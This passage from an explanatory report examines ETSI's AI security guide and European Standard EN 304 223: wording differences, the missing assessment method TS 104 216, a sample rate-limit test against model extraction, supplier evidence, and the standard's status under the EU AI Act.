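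Provision 5.2.1-4.1 refers to clause 5.2.2 for "relevant provisions for open source", but that clause covers infrastructure and contains nothing about open source. ETSI added this reference, which was not in the UK Code, and kept it in the European Standard.

The conditions in the provisions help show which duties apply to a developer. Developers have to protect model weights that could be confidential (5.2.1-4.2), so this duty doesn't cover published weights. They should also check that outputs don't reveal non-public aspects of the model or its training data (5.2.5-4), which still matters if they have released the weights but not the data.

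Other duties become more important when a model is open. Because copies circulate, the open-access team publishes cryptographic hashes on model hubs, its website and its code repository so that users can detect a tampered copy (5.2.4-1.2). It can't force anyone to update, so it advises customers who must keep using an old version to run it in a sandbox (5.4.1-1.1).

ETSI's definition of a Developer expressly covers open-source models, so the caveat doesn't exempt open-source developers as a group. The definition also covers anyone who adapts such a model, so the law firm that combines the open model with its confidential casework is probably a Developer as well as a System Operator, and it is the custodian of the casework. The original team can't monitor or patch the firm's copy, so most of the day-to-day duties fall on the firm.

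## How the guide supports the European Standard EN 304 223

ETSI published the guide seven months before it adopted the European Standard, so the guide never mentions EN 304 223. In the scope clause, ETSI says only that the guide should support future standards on AI security, including specifications that could inform assurance and certification programmes.

EN 304 223 cites the guide twice, once for the AI lifecycle and examples of implementation, and once for guidance on different types of AI system. Both citations are informative, so the guide may help a reader but isn't required for conformance. Copying every example in the guide also doesn't prove that an organisation has met the Standard's provisions.

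The guide's examples are the main reason to follow the citation. The guide covers the lifecycle in little more than a diagram and a short paragraph. The European Standard is more helpful on this topic because it matches the five phases to the four lifecycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms that treats design and development as a single stage.

The citation gives no date or version, so under ETSI's rules it refers to the latest version of the guide. ETSI could therefore add a scenario about agents, or correct a misquoted provision, without another national vote.

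### The vote and national adoption

ETSI treats the European Standard as a new edition of TS 104 223, which it lists as version 1.1.1 in the standard's history. National standards organisations consulted on the draft and voted on it from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI adopted the standard on the day the vote closed and published it the same month.

The standard still contains some leftovers, although IoT Insider describes it as extensively reviewed. The definition of End-users still explains that the group exists because "the voluntary Code" placed expectations on the other roles. This must mean the UK Code, which the standard doesn't mention anywhere else. Provision 5.2.1-4 refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause covers the supply chain and has no such details. The guide's entry for 5.2.1-4 is more useful for securing data.

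National organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's edition has been valid since 31 December 2025. The Slovenian edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), followed on 6 January.

Adoption makes EN 304 223 a national standard, but companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or a law requires it. National standards organisations have no duty to adopt the guide, because it is a Technical Report.

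### How the wording differs

The provisions have kept their numbers, so a reader can look up any provision of the European Standard in the guide. But at least six of the guide's quotations differ from the standard's final text by more than punctuation or a cross-reference.

| Provision | Quoted in the guide | European Standard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1 | Training "updated where necessary" | "updated" | Less room to decide that no update is needed |
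| 5.1.2-1 | "potential" risks | "associated" risks | Very little |
| 5.2.2-2 | "appropriate controls" on an API | "controls" | Little, as the controls must still mitigate attacks |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test all systems "that are released" | "released to System Operators and/or End-users" | Slightly narrower |
| 5.3.1-3 | Support "affected End-users" | "End-users" | Slightly broader, but only a recommendation |
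| 5.4.2-3 | Monitor internal states "where they feel this could" help | "where this could" help | Depends less on the organisation's own opinion |

The differences in 5.1.1-1, 5.1.2-1 and 5.4.2-3 are the guide's misquotations of the specification, so they are older than the European Standard.

Provision 5.2.5-1 is the only one whose wording might require less of an organisation than the guide suggests. A company that passes a model to another developer for further training could argue that it has released nothing to System Operators or End-users. The open-access team couldn't rely on that argument, because organisations that download and deploy its model are System Operators.

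The guide's examples still fit the final text. However, where the guide has buyers ask suppliers about TS 104 223, they should now ask about EN 304 223 and name the version, currently V2.1.1.

### The missing assessment method

ETSI says that organisations can use the guide to define test scenarios and develop a test plan. The guide can help them decide what to test, but it does not set criteria for passing or explain how to verify conformity.

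With the help of several entries in the guide, an assessor could trace a threat to a control and then to a test result. Under 5.1.2-2, ETSI advises Developers to document each standard control in the design and link it to test cases that check whether it works. Under 5.2.5-1, the threat model determines what to test. For 5.2.5-4, ETSI recommends two open-source tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, for building tests with hostile inputs.

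ETSI intends to supply the assessment method in a separate specification, TS 104 216, but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The notice that Wired-Gov reposted in January 2026 described it as still in development. It was not among the four publications on the committee's ETSI page in July, though that page is not a full list. In the European Standard, ETSI writes that TS 104 216 "provides guidance" on evaluating and validating AI systems, as if the document were already available.

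Without an agreed way to check an AI system against the provisions, a buyer has little basis for full confidence in its security. ETSI was therefore premature when, in announcing the European Standard, it quoted Scott Cadzow, the committee's chair, as saying that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

### From a provision to a test

Provision 5.2.2-2 requires a Developer that offers an API to outside customers to mitigate attacks through that API with controls such as a limit on how often customers can use the model. This requirement shows how much has to be settled in TS 104 216.

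In the guide's example, the LLM platform limits each user's requests per minute. It monitors for sudden spikes in repetitive queries, which could mean someone is trying to reverse engineer the model. It also puts a gateway in front of its APIs to authenticate users and log each request.

An assessor could turn this example into a test with four steps:

1. Check that the company's threat model covers model extraction and that the company has recorded its reasons for choosing the limit.
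2. Send requests from a test account faster than the limit allows, and check that the gateway refuses and logs the excess.
3. Spread similar queries over several accounts, keeping each below the limit, and see whether the monitoring raises an alert.
4. Find out what the company's staff did about the alert.

The second step has a clear result, but passing it proves little, because a limit of 60 requests a minute still allows one account to make 86,400 requests a day, or about 2.6 million in 30 days. Whether that is enough to copy something valuable depends on the model and on what the attacker wants.

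The provision does not specify a limit and the guide leaves the number blank, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same API complies. TS 104 216 should probably explain how to judge a company's reasons for the limit it chose.

Other provisions are much easier to test. Under 5.2.4-1.2, an assessor can download the open-access team's model, compute its cryptographic hash and compare it with the published hash.

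Provision 5.1.2-2 is among the hardest to assess. It requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but in 5.1.3-4 ETSI accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. It would be unreasonable to fail a system because one attack succeeded, so assessors need a way to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable and how serious they can be.

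ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008 in January 2026, a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining. A company could use it to repeat the rate-limit test after each release. But ETSI presents TS 104 008 as a general method that also covers quality, safety, transparency and governance. Someone still has to decide what counts as meeting each provision of the European Standard.

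### Evidence from suppliers

Provision 5.1.2-7 requires due diligence on external providers and recommends ensuring that they adhere to the standard. In the guide, the chatbot's developers ask their cloud and LLM providers for evidence that they comply with the specification. The specification was a month old when the guide came out, and there was no agreed way to produce such evidence. A supplier could assess itself or pay a consultant to do so, but buyers had no common method for comparing the assessments.

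The open-access team's entry is more realistic. If a provider has no specific evidence, the team reads the provider's documentation, judges how well it meets the provisions and records the findings on a wiki page.

Larger buyers should probably do something similar until TS 104 216 is available. They could ask a supplier for things the provisions already require, such as a published policy on reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4) and a security test before release (5.2.5-1). The supplier may not want to share the full test report, but the buyer would still learn more from a summary than from a general statement of compliance.

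### Annex A and ETSI's other documents

Annex A of the guide could help an assessor find background material in ETSI's other publications. The assessor will also need general security standards for Principles 2 and 11, which ETSI describes in the annex as not specific to AI.

Two documents in the guide's reference list look particularly relevant to assessment. TR 104 066 covers security testing of AI, and TR 103 305-2, part of ETSI's series on critical security controls, covers measurement and auditing. Both are Technical Reports, so they can't replace TS 104 216.

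### Revision and use by late 2026

ETSI does not appear to have revised the guide since May 2025, and as of January 2026 DSIT had not yet made its promised update to the UK Code. A British organisation that wants to claim conformity with the European Standard should therefore work from ETSI's text.

It is unclear how many organisations use the guide or the standard. Intertek, a testing company, recommends baseline standards to demonstrate due diligence and support the purchase of secure AI, but it promotes its own red-teaming service in the same article. The national editions do not show that organisations use the standard, because national adoption is compulsory.

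### Status under the EU AI Act

Conforming to EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, that presumption comes from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a high-risk AI system conforms to one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

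The Estonian catalogue lists no directives or regulations for EN 304 223. The standard also has no annex matching its provisions to articles of the AI Act, as a harmonised standard normally would. Its origins also suggest that it was not written as a harmonised standard for the Act. Slides by Cadzow (2025) describe the specification as based on the UK's public consultation, and ETSI (2025) compared the Act's standardisation needs with its own work programme in a separate report, TR 104 065.

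One online catalogue lists the current stage of the ETSI specification as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)", which could mislead readers because it looks like a reference to the Official Journal. The label seems to be automatic, and a Technical Specification can't be a harmonised standard in any case.

The cybersecurity standard intended for the AI Act is a separate project of CEN and CENELEC, the other two standards bodies that the EU officially recognises. Their joint AI committee has been preparing prEN 18282 to support Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. ETSI seems to have expected this division of work, since the guide refers readers under 5.1.2-4 to JTC21024, another project of the same committee, for risk management under the Act.

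*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. The study draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI. AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, still described these standards as awaiting approval in guidance that was online in March 2026.

Work done to meet the European Standard should still help a provider with Article 15, which lists several of the attacks that the guide covers, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. The provider could reuse its threat models, controls and test results, but it would have to show for itself how they meet the article.

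The guide's fraud detector is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring. The hiring chatbot is probably high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. The chatbot's provider can use the guide to choose and test controls now, but should record the results in enough detail to check them against the CEN-CENELEC standard later.
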